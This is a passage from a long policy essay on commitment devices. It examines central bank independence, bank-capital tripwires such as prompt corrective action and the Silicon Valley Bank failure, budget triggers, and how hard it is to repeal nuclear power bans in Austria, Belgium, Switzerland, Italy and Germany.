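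Sixteen countries is a small sample, and Germans had reason to dislike inflation after the hyperinflation of 1923. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that banks and other lenders, who lose when prices rise, produced both the independence and the low inflation. Lewis's study of agencies is open to the same doubt, since strong coalitions may explain its results too. *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, 1997) found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation after controlling for other differences between countries.

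Later studies have found more support for central bank independence, but the results are mixed. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured results showing an effect on inflation, but that an effect remained after they corrected for this. In a separate study of more than 100 countries published the same year, they found no general relation between independence and inflation, with a significant effect in only a minority of countries. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in developing countries, especially in democracies.

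Part of the disagreement comes from measuring laws instead of practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti showed in 1992 that inflation in developing countries was closely related to how often central bank governors lost their jobs, but only weakly related to the text of the law. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), found that granting central banks independence reduced inflation most in countries with moderate checks on their politicians. Where checks were weak, governments could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, policy needed less correction. They also found signs that governments that lost control of the central bank increased public spending instead.

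Some evidence comes closer to isolating the cause. When Britain's new government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, investors immediately expected lower inflation, judging by bond prices. Nothing else about the country's attitude to inflation had changed that day. Thomas Drechsel (2024) studied political pressure on the Federal Reserve, using records of presidents' meetings and calls with its officials and the case of Richard Nixon pressuring its chairman, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would eventually raise prices by more than 8 percent.

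Together, these studies make it likely that independence lowers inflation, but by less than the 1993 comparison implied and only where politicians respect it. Burns had legal protection throughout, but he was also Nixon's friend and appointee, and no rule on removal prevents a president from appointing a friend.

Safety reviewers are harder to protect from political pressure than central banks. When a president bullies a central bank, lenders notice within hours and charge the government more to borrow. No comparable group penalizes a government for bullying a reactor inspector, and the harm may take decades to appear.

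### Advising and refusing

A reviewer who can only advise relies on other people to act. The National Transportation Safety Board says that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations, but adopting costly ones can take a long time. The board began urging railways to install automatic braking in about 1970. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

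Independent advisers have more influence when someone outside the government can punish it for ignoring them. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, its independent fiscal adviser. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within a month. Unfunded tax cuts would have alarmed lenders even with a forecast, but the lack of one made them trust the plan less. In 2024 Parliament allowed the office to publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government again announced such measures without a forecast.

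A reviewer with the power to refuse does not need such an ally. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up with a small reactor design, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents, and Oklo could not build without a licence. But the power to refuse also gives a government more reason to control the reviewer, and it makes the reviewer's mistakes do more harm, as the reformers argue about the NRC. Advisers can be dismissed too, as the transportation board's vice-chairman was by Trump in May 2025, but American law is now more likely to protect them than reviewers who can refuse.

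A designer might try to get around this by having a protected reviewer report a fact and having the law dictate what follows. Congress tried this in a 1985 law on the budget deficit, which had the Comptroller General calculate spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement the next year because an officer whom only Congress could remove was in effect executing the law. Congress had included a fallback in case this happened, under which the cuts needed a fresh vote in both houses. After the 2026 rulings, a law can probably still require a vote in Congress or a public answer from an official in response to a report.

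## Do tripwires work when the moment comes?

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 72 American banks that were having trouble meeting minimum capital standards. It concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with troubled banks. In about half of the cases, their efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed whatever had depleted it. Banks usually improved after regulators used their strongest powers, but regulators may have reserved those powers for banks they thought they could still save.

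An official who closes a bank today will certainly face angry owners, while a bank left open may recover. Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to act even though the condition for action has been met. It was expensive in the 1980s, when insolvent savings institutions stayed open and took bigger risks to win back their losses. GAO asked for a "tripwire system" that would tie prompt and forceful action to specific unsafe practices, and Congress passed a version of it in December 1991.

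### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs a measure, somebody to take the measurement, a threshold, a required action, and a rule about who may waive the action. It can fail at any of these points.

A tripwire may trigger too late if it relies on a lagging indicator, a measure that moves only after the underlying problem is serious. Bank capital lags because a borrower may be in trouble for months before the bank writes down the loan. Tests of AI models can also lag if testers underestimate what a model can do.

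Whoever takes the measurement may prefer a flattering result. Banks, for example, calculate their own capital, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) reported large later revisions to the equity that failing banks had first declared.

A lenient threshold detects a problem too late to do much about it, while a strict one forces action against banks that would have been fine. The action may be too mild to matter, or so drastic that nobody wants to carry it out. If the people who would suffer from it can waive it, they probably will. Forbidding every waiver is also risky because the trigger may be wrong, which was Schelling's worry about the smoker.

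### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 law created prompt corrective action, a rule that sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires harsher steps as a bank falls into lower categories. Common equity is roughly the shareholders' own money. Tier 1 capital adds a few similar instruments, and total capital adds some long-term debt and reserves against bad loans. Regulators divide each of these three measures by the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by unweighted assets.

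The ratios below come from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, as of June 2026. Most of the required steps are in *Title 12* of the U.S. Code.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized (this applies to every bank) |
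| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | As above, plus limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one further measure, such as a forced sale of shares or a merger; no bonuses or raises for senior executives without approval |
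| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver within 90 days, unless the regulator and the deposit insurer agree on something better |

A bank has to meet every ratio to stay in the top two categories, and missing one drops it into a lower category.

The law still lets regulators delay closing a failing bank, but makes this harder than it was in the 1980s. To keep a critically undercapitalized bank open after 90 days, its regulator must document its reasons and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and will pay if the bank fails. The permission expires after another 90 days unless both agree again. After roughly a year, a bank that still hasn't recovered must close unless it is solvent, is keeping to an approved plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing its share of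 bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they don't expect it to fail. If it fails anyway at a large cost to the insurance fund, an inspector general has to publish a review of how the regulator supervised it.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, which count as $800 million after risk weighting. It has $80 million of common equity and $10 million of reserves that count towards total capital. Suppose also that it replaces each loan it writes off, so its assets stay the same. Its ratios are 11.25 percent for total capital (90/800), 10 percent for Tier 1 and 8 percent for leverage, so it is well capitalized.

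The bank then loses $16 million on office buildings. Total capital falls to 9.25 percent, and the bank drops to the "adequately capitalized" category. Another $12 million of losses takes the ratio to 7.75 percent. The bank is now undercapitalized, although its leverage ratio of 5.2 percent still meets the standard for the top category. It has to submit a recovery plan, which its parent company must guarantee for up to 5 percent of the bank's assets, or $50 million. The bank can't grow until the regulator accepts the plan.

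The bank needs only $2 million to get back to 8 percent, but investors suspect that there are more bad loans and stay away. A further $16 million of losses brings total capital down to 5.75 percent. The law now requires the regulator to intervene and to force a sale of shares or a merger, unless it decides that this wouldn't help. The bank loses another $16 million, which leaves $20 million of equity, or exactly 2 percent of its assets. If that happens on 1 March, a receiver should take over by 30 May.

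The insurance fund should lose nothing if the bank's books are right, because they show $20 million more in assets than debts. But the books may overstate what the assets are worth. The inspectors general of three agencies reviewed 190 failed banks and found that outside valuers had priced the banks' assets at a median of 36 percent below book value. At that discount, this bank's assets would fetch $640 million on the day it closed, against $980 million of debts. The discount partly reflects the low prices of a forced sale in a slump, but a cushion of 2 percent, or even 8, could not cover a gap that large.

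### The banking crisis after 2007

When regulators wrote the rule's details in 1992, the FDIC expected them to affect 325 institutions. A year later, fewer than 1 percent of banks were in the three lowest categories. American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant* credited the economy. The rule may have helped too. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios after it took effect without taking on riskier loans. No large wave of failures tested the rule until the financial crisis.

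GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund an estimated total of almost $60 billion. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories, which trigger prompt corrective action. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Another 25 banks failed without falling that low. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1 percent at those that hadn't. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition, the process appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance.

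The main weakness was using capital as the tripwire. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, which left little time for a recovery plan. Regulators usually knew about the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. But regulators often acted late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and mid-2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. That share later fell to about 22 percent.

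Peek and Rosengren's *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* (1996) had predicted this, since examiners know far more about a bank than its capital ratio. *History of the Eighties*, an FDIC symposium volume, reported that in most cases during the 1980s, supervisors had restricted troubled banks before the later rule would have required it. If so, the rule required less than supervisors were usually doing already, and it could have helped only with the banks they were neglecting.

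The best evidence for the rule comes from bank closures. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that regulators had promptly closed the 117 critically undercapitalized institutions it examined. One quarter before failure, the median bank had equity of 1.76 percent of assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent for banks that failed between 1980 and 1994. The inspectors general credited the rule with limiting forbearance and keeping desperate banks from gambling. Regulators also told GAO that state officials could point to the rule when under heavy pressure to leave a bank open.

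Regulators closed banks sooner, as measured by the banks' books, but failures did not become cheaper. The inspectors general put the loss rate at commercial banks at about 25 percent of assets, up from 11 percent in the earlier period, while the rate at savings institutions hardly changed. The FDIC warned that its loss estimates were provisional. The property crash was severe, so losses might have been worse without the rule. These figures show that the rule changed what regulators did, but not how much money that saved.

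A better measure might have saved more money. *Close failing banks before they cost US billions of dollars, says study* (2017) describes work by Rebel Cole and Lawrence White on 433 banks that closed between 2007 and 2014. By their alternative ratios, the banks crossed the 2 percent line an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed, and closing them earlier could have saved up to $18.5 billion. *Fixing prompt corrective action* recommends a ratio that compares a bank's bad loans with its capital. In a simple version, the invented bank with $64 million of equity, $10 million of reserves and $60 million of loans in default would score (64 + 10 − 60)/1,000, or 1.4 percent. It would face closure while still being adequately capitalized under the official rule. These savings are easier to find in hindsight, because the sample contains only banks that closed.

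### What GAO proposed

GAO surveyed 29 experts, and 23 wanted to change the rule. The three most popular options were adjusting the thresholds to each bank's risks, raising all the thresholds, and adding a trigger that didn't depend on capital. Higher thresholds would give the insurance fund a larger buffer, but they would catch more healthy banks and still rely on capital, which is a lagging indicator. Thresholds adjusted for risk would affect only the banks that took the risks, but they would make the rule more complicated.

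An additional trigger would address the delay. GAO's model combined capital with earnings, bad loans, cash-like assets and unstable funding. In early 2008, its estimated chance of failure within a year averaged 20 percent for banks that later failed without tripping the rule, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but four out of five banks with such a score would survive the year. Closing them all would be unreasonable, while a freeze on growth would be much easier to justify, so an early trigger probably has to come with a mild action.

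Congress had already tried something similar in the 1991 law, which also told regulators to set numerical standards for earnings and asset quality so that they would step in before capital fell. In 1994 Congress left the capital trigger in force but let regulators issue general guidelines instead of the numerical standards, and most of them then hardly used their power to step in early.

Regulators generally agreed with GAO's recommendation to consider the options, although the FDIC worried that triggers not based on capital could have unintended consequences. In 2013 the regulators raised the capital ratios. By June 2015, according to GAO, they were still considering other triggers and had adopted none.

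### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as its technology start-up customers raised money. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, its parent company had about $16 billion of equity, and the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them. Accounting rules let it carry those bonds at cost, so the loss did not reduce its capital. Its common equity ratio was about 12 percent, far above the 6.5 percent required for the top regulatory category.

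On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. It would still have counted as well capitalized after the loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the morning of 10 March, when the state regulator closed the bank. The 45-day deadline for a recovery plan and the 90-day deadline for closure suit a slow decline, but more than 90 percent of this bank's deposits were above the insured limit and could be withdrawn at once.

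If every bond had been counted at its market price, the bank's equity would have been less than 1 percent of its assets months earlier. Bankers rightly object that this calculation leaves out a gain, since cheap deposits are worth more to a bank when interest rates rise, but that gain lasts only as long as depositors stay.

Supervisors could have acted under existing law, which lets the Federal Reserve treat a bank as if it were one category lower if examiners have rated its management or liquidity less than satisfactory and it hasn't fixed the problem. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate. FedFin, a consultancy, said strong earnings had made them reluctant and also blamed the regulators for never adopting GAO's triggers. Examiners had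 similarly told the inspectors general in 2011 that it was hard to persuade anybody that a profitable bank was in danger.

The 2018 loosening of bank supervision had let banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank keep excluding from their capital any losses on bonds they might sell. In July 2023 regulators proposed to end that exemption, and the proposals of March 2026 include a version of the idea. Ending the exemption would not have caught Silicon Valley Bank, because most of its losses were on bonds it meant to keep. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital. In October 2025, by contrast, two regulators proposed to reserve formal action for practices likely to do material financial harm, arguing that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork. The argument has some merit, since a bank with 31 findings may not know which one could make it fail.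 But examiners who must first show that a practice will probably do financial harm may not act until the harm has occurred.

### Contingent bonds

After 2008, many European banks sold bonds that pay more interest but lose their value, or turn into shares, when the bank gets into trouble. The contract usually names a capital ratio, often 7 percent, at which this happens automatically. It may also let officials order it.

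Credit Suisse had issued about 16 billion Swiss francs of bonds that were to be written down if its capital fell too low. In March 2023, as depositors left, the Swiss government arranged a sale to its rival UBS. The bank's last reported common equity ratio was about 14 percent, twice the level that would trigger a write-down under the contracts. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, nevertheless ordered the bonds written down to zero, relying on a clause about extraordinary government support and an emergency decree issued the same day. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before any bondholder does, received about 3 billion francs.

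In October 2025 a Swiss court held that the write-down was unlawful. The court reasoned that the bank had met its capital requirements and that the government's support had supplied cash, not capital, so the contractual condition for a write-down had not been met. FINMA said it would appeal. The ruling gives the next regulator in the same position a reason to hesitate before ordering a write-down.

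The numerical trigger was also not met at Banco Popular in Spain, which failed after a run in 2017 with a reported capital ratio of about 10 percent. Officials again decided to wipe out the bonds. An automatic trigger leaves officials no room for forbearance, but in both cases it was tied to a number that hardly moved. The officials took account of what was really happening, but in the Swiss case their decision led to litigation.

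### Budget triggers

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which the Supreme Court partly struck down, set deficit targets that fell from about $172 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than a small margin, automatic cuts would follow across most programmes that Congress had not exempted, with half coming from defence. Republicans were supposed to dread the defence cuts and Democrats the rest, so that both parties would agree on a more sensible alternative.

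The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings trigger cut about $12 billion in 1986. When the targets became painful in 1987, Congress moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993. By the autumn of 1990 a recession had begun, and the law would have required cuts of about $85 billion, or roughly a third of spending on the affected programmes. Congress replaced the targets instead. The deficit for 1991, originally supposed to be zero, was $269 billion.

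The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 threatened spending cuts so severe that people expected Congress to cancel them, which also removed the reason to bargain early. The deficit test was weak too, because it counted only the forecast at the start of the fiscal year, so Congress could pass it with optimistic assumptions instead of savings. In 1989 Congress moved a military payday from 1 October to 29 September, which shifted nearly $3 billion of spending into a fiscal year that had already passed the test. The deficit also depended on the economy, so Congress could miss a target without voting to raise spending or cut taxes.

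The law that replaced it in 1990 capped the spending Congress approves each year and required lawmakers to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. They could control both. Spending under the caps fell as a share of the economy through the 1990s, helped by the end of the Cold War, and the budget reached a surplus in 1998. With the deficit gone, Congress began to use the exception for emergencies. In 1999 it classed $4.5 billion for the next year's census as emergency spending, although the Constitution has required a census every ten years since 1790.

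Congress passed another budget trigger in 2010, then cancelled or postponed the cuts every time they came due over the next fifteen years. Congress sets the measure, the threshold and the action, and can waive all three in the same vote that breaks the budget. By contrast, a bank regulator who wants to keep a failing bank open needs the FDIC's agreement.

### Bans that lift on a condition

A tripwire can also work in reverse, by keeping a ban in force until a condition is met. In June 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of the most radioactive waste. The legislature would have 100 legislative days to reject the finding. Plants already under construction could go ahead. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because a state may regulate the economics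 of power plants, though not their radiation safety.

California's condition has never been met. Congress promised in 1982 that the federal government would start taking nuclear waste by 1998, and chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987. Nevada fought the plan, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011. Finland has since built an underground repository, but that doesn't meet the condition because California's law requires approval by the United States.

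A ban of this kind stays in place if nobody acts, so delay and deadlock preserve it, and the people who want the technology have to produce the evidence. But the ban also gives its supporters a reason to oppose any solution to the problem that justifies it. Someone who dislikes reactors for other reasons, for example, gains when a waste site fails.

For decades, California's ban and the similar ones that other states passed faced little pressure, because American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1979 and the late 2000s. Pressure returned when states began to worry about emissions and then about electricity for data centres, and several legislatures lifted or loosened their bans before the waste problem was solved. Wisconsin repealed its conditional ban in 2016, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors under a 2023 law and large ones under a law signed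 in January 2026.

Other states kept their bans but changed the terms. In 2017 Kentucky stopped requiring a means of permanent waste disposal and instead required a plan to store the waste safely, which a plant owner can meet without a federal repository. In 2022 Connecticut exempted the site of its existing nuclear plant. California's legislature did not pass several bills to exempt small reactors, and its ban was still in place at the end of 2025. In 2022 the state voted to keep its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, running for five more years, which the 1976 law did not prevent because it covered only new plants.

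## Does making a limit harder to repeal keep it in place?

Wisconsin, Montana and West Virginia repealed their bans on new nuclear plants by an ordinary vote of the legislature. Austria's ban is in its constitution, and lifting it would take two-thirds of the votes in the lower house of parliament. European countries have protected their limits on nuclear power in very different ways, and most have had reason to reconsider them since 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices.

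### Forms of entrenchment

The most familiar method is to put the rule in a constitution. Amending Austria's constitution takes two-thirds of the votes cast in the lower house, the Nationalrat, with at least half its members present. A third of the members of either chamber can then force a referendum. In Belgium, parliament first declares which articles it wants to change, an election follows, and the new parliament needs a two-thirds majority to change them. Constitutional rules usually have an enforcer too. Austria's Constitutional Court can strike down an ordinary law that conflicts with them, and the government cannot overrule the court by an ordinary vote.

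Some legislatures have set supermajority requirements by ordinary statute. New Zealand's Electoral Act lets Parliament change the voting age only with the votes of 75 percent of its members or a majority in a referendum. This requirement does not cover its own repeal, so a bare majority could remove it and then change the voting age, but the parties have so far respected it. In November 2022 Parliament voted to add a similar clause to a water bill, requiring the votes of 60 percent of members for any future privatisation. Lawyers objected that a temporary majority was protecting a contested policy, and the government removed the clause within weeks. In February 2024 a new coalition with 55 percent of the seats repealed the water legislation.

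A required referendum gives voters a veto. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a popular vote on any new statute, including one that repeals an old limit, by signing a petition within 100 days. A majority of voters decides. Changes to the Swiss constitution always go to a vote and also need a majority in most cantons. Italians can repeal a statute by referendum, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes.

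Rules of procedure can also protect a law. The US Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills, which shields existing statutes from repeal by a narrow majority. But senators can change this rule by a simple majority, as they did for judges in 2013 and 2017.

### Can a legislature bind its successors?

In the United States, a statute generally can't make itself harder to repeal. Vermeule and Posner's *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) quotes the doctrine that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors." If Congress banned a technology and added that only a three-fifths vote could lift the ban, a later Congress could still repeal it by a simple majority. British courts have traditionally taken the same view of Parliament.

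Contracts can make repeal expensive even where a statute cannot restrict later votes. During the savings crisis of the 1980s, US regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to firms that took over insolvent savings institutions, and Congress withdrew it in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts.

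Vermeule and Posner want courts to drop the doctrine that one legislature cannot bind the next. They find no good basis for it in the Constitution's text, democratic principle or efficiency. Legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, build dams or go to war, and a later Congress has to pay the debt whether or not its voters approved of the spending. Making a law hard to repeal would also encourage people to rely on it, which was the benefit Kydland and Prescott saw in fixed rules. And a Congress that lost some freedom to its predecessors would gain the power to bind later ones.

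The worry is that a party in its last weeks in power, with only 51 senators, could require 60 votes to repeal everything it had passed. A new majority of 55 could then change little. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, replied to Vermeule and Posner, and the courts have kept the doctrine that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes the underlying trade-off, in which stable law lets people plan but frustrates majorities.

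One remedy would be to require as many votes to add a lock as to remove it, as Austria's constitution does. The drawback is that only limits with very broad support could then get a lock, and those are the limits least in danger of repeal at the time. The lock would help only if support later shrank.

### Entrenchment by practical means

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that lawyers have concentrated on formal entrenchment through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment. Politicians can get the same result through what the paper calls functional entrenchment, by passing policies that strengthen their allies, weaken their opponents or change who belongs to the political community. On the blog OnLabor, Sachs gave the example of white conservatives in the American South, who used restrictive labour laws in the 1940s to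 protect their hold on power.

Airline deregulation fits this description, even if Congress did not plan it that way. The airlines that grew up under it protected it better than a clause requiring 60 Senate votes for repeal could have, and no court would object to that kind of protection. Levinson and Sachs ask why the law condemns formal entrenchment but ignores or pardons the functional kind. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) discusses William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's related idea that some ordinary American statutes become entrenched through successful social movements and the agencies that carry out the statutes.

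Constitutions may depend on practical means too. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why constitutional commitments work at all, since the people they restrain are often powerful enough to ignore them. Part of the answer is that parties and businesses have planned around the constitution as a whole. A government that defied the court over one clause would put other clauses it relies on at risk.

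### Nuclear power in five countries

Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start it. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute the next month. The owners kept the plant in working order for years. In 1985, a year before the Chernobyl accident, a last attempt in parliament to reopen the question fell short of the two-thirds majority that the parties treated as necessary, and the owners gave up.

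Parliament added a constitutional act in 1999. *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999) prohibits building any plant that produces energy by nuclear fission, or starting one that already exists, with no exception for safer designs.

The Austrian ban is still in force, although some prominent politicians now question it. Karl Nehammer, a former chancellor, called nuclear power stable and clean in September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Czernohorszky ad Nehammer* (2026). On 1 December Norbert Hofer, a former infrastructure minister who now works for the energy-technology company Emerald Horizon, proposed amending the 1978 statute. He would keep the ban on conventional reactors but allow new types that he described as inherently safe, according to the company's press release, APA-OTS's *Droughts and the AI Era* (2026). He cited low rivers and rising demand for electricity,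 including from AI data centres. Amending the statute would not be enough to allow them, because the constitutional act covers every kind of fission plant.

Hofer's party, the FPÖ (2026), said the same day that he was giving a private opinion and that the party would not try to loosen the ban. The Social Democratic SPÖ (2026) cited an April poll in which 76 percent of Austrians were glad to have no nuclear plant.

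Belgium relied on an ordinary statute. The 2003 law barred new reactors and set a 40-year limit for the country's seven existing ones. World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* describes amendments in 2013 and 2015 that postponed closures. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government agreed to keep the two newest reactors running for ten more years. Only two of the seven closed at the original 40-year limit.

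Green parties had pushed for Belgium's nuclear phase-out, and repeal was out of the question while they were in government, according to The Brussels Times' *'A new energy era'*. The next coalition did not include them, and in May 2025 the lower house voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to remove the closure dates and the ban on new plants. The 2003 act still exists, with a new title and roughly the opposite purpose, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*.

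In 2017, 58 percent of Swiss voters approved a law that barred new nuclear plants and let existing ones keep running. Parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026. Opponents then collected 131,793 signatures, more than twice the number they needed, so the repeal goes to a popular vote on 28 February 2027. Nuclear power provides just under 30 percent of the electricity Switzerland generates. The country imported about a fifth of its winter electricity in 2025–26, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

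Lifting the Swiss ban may not lead to a new nuclear plant soon. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), from the opponents' campaign Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes the head of production at the utility BKW as saying that new plants are unrealistic under present conditions. The FDP, a centre-right party that wants to lift the ban, promises that voters would also have the last word on any specific project, according to cash.ch's *FDP lanciert Ja-Kampagne zum Kernenergiegesetz*.

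Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the last two plants closed in 1990. In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring it back. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94 percent of voters rejected new reactors in a second referendum, which stopped the plan. Italian referendums of this kind repeal statutes but do not add a ban to the constitution. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2012, in a case about local public services, that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed unless the political situation or the facts have changed. This protection weakens as years pass.

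In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 to 51, to a law that gives the government twelve months to write rules for new reactors but does not authorise any reactor. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Los Angeles Times) cites a June survey in which about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant.

Germany changed its nuclear power policy by ordinary statute three times in a decade. Parliament adopted a phase-out in 2002, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and shortened them again in 2011 after Fukushima. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. A simple majority could repeal the phase-out. A group of former plant managers told the government in June that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

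But German law also requires the owners to dismantle closed plants promptly. On 7 October 2026 Bavaria's environment ministry issued the final demolition permit for Isar 2, one of the last three, although the minister had repeatedly called the phase-out a mistake. *Abrissgenehmigung für Isar 2* (2026), a polemic against the demolition, argued that he could have delayed it. In 2025 a bank estimated that reviving six closed reactors would cost €21 billion to €42 billion, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein*. The demolition works like the speed bumps in Providence, on a much larger scale.

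| Country | Lock | Years held | Pressure | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Statute of 1978; constitutional act of 1999 | 48, of which 27 in the constitution | A finished plant until 1985, then little until 2026 | In force |
| Belgium | Ordinary statute of 2003 | 22, with several postponed closures | Reactors supplied about half of the electricity; high prices after 2022 | Repealed in May 2025 |
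| Switzerland | Statute that voters approved in 2017; they can veto its repeal | 9 | Winter imports and fear of shortages | In force; parliament voted to lift it, popular vote in February 2027 |
| Italy | Referendums of 1987 and 2011 | 22 (1987–2009) and 15 (2011–2026) | Dependence on imported energy; high prices after 2022 | Enabling law passed; no reactor authorised |
| Germany | Ordinary statute; demolition of the plants | 24 for the ban on new plants; 3 since the last reactors closed | High prices after 2022; calls for a restart | In force; demolition under way |

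### Did the locks matter?

Austria's ban is the hardest to repeal and has lasted the longest. But Austria gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, and it has never run a nuclear power plant, so no company or workforce stood to lose one. It can also import electricity from neighbours that run reactors, which the constitutional act does not forbid. In terms of the worked example, the benefit of lifting the ban has probably been small since the mid-1980s.

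The ban's hardest test came between 1978 and 1985, when a finished plant stood idle and the ban was only an ordinary statute. The parties' understanding that any change needed a two-thirds majority may have helped preserve it, though they could have dropped that understanding at any time. By 1999 nobody in parliament was pushing for a reactor. Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) credits the country's course to both the constitutional ban and a consensus among the parties. The consensus came first, so it is probably the main reason the ban has lasted so far.

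Denmark's case makes the constitutional lock look even less important. Its parliament resolved in 1985 not to build nuclear plants, and the resolution held for forty years, though it was weaker than a statute. Denmark also had no reactors to close. In May 2025, two-thirds of the members of parliament supported a study of nuclear power.

The vote counts elsewhere give only a rough idea of what a two-thirds rule would have done, because legislators may vote differently when their votes can block a bill. Belgium's repeal would have passed, since its 102 votes were 68 percent of all the seats in the chamber, but the constitutional procedure would have required an election first. In Italy, World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that the lower house voted 155 to 86 with eight abstentions, or 62 percent in favour. The Senate vote was 58 percent in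 favour, so a two-thirds rule would have blocked the law in both chambers.

Austria's two-thirds requirement could matter in future. The FPÖ and the conservative ÖVP won 108 of the Nationalrat's 183 seats in 2024. If both changed their minds about nuclear power, they could repeal an ordinary statute together, but they would be 14 votes short of two-thirds with every member voting.

The Swiss referendum rule, by contrast, protects the ban from parliament but not from voters. If most voters have changed their minds since 2017, the ban will end. The February result will show whether opinion has changed. A vote to keep the ban would be good evidence that the referendum rule stopped a repeal, because parliament has already voted for one.

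### What delay is worth

Whether a lock stops repeal or only delays it depends on how opinion changes. Suppose that 40 percent of legislators want to lift a ban and that the share grows by 2 percentage points a year. The share reaches half after five years and two-thirds after a little more than thirteen, so requiring a two-thirds vote delays repeal by about eight years. If the share instead peaks at 60 percent and then falls, an ordinary ban will probably be repealed, but one that takes a two-thirds vote to lift will survive. A lock is therefore most useful against a temporary swing in opinion, such as one that follows a price shock.

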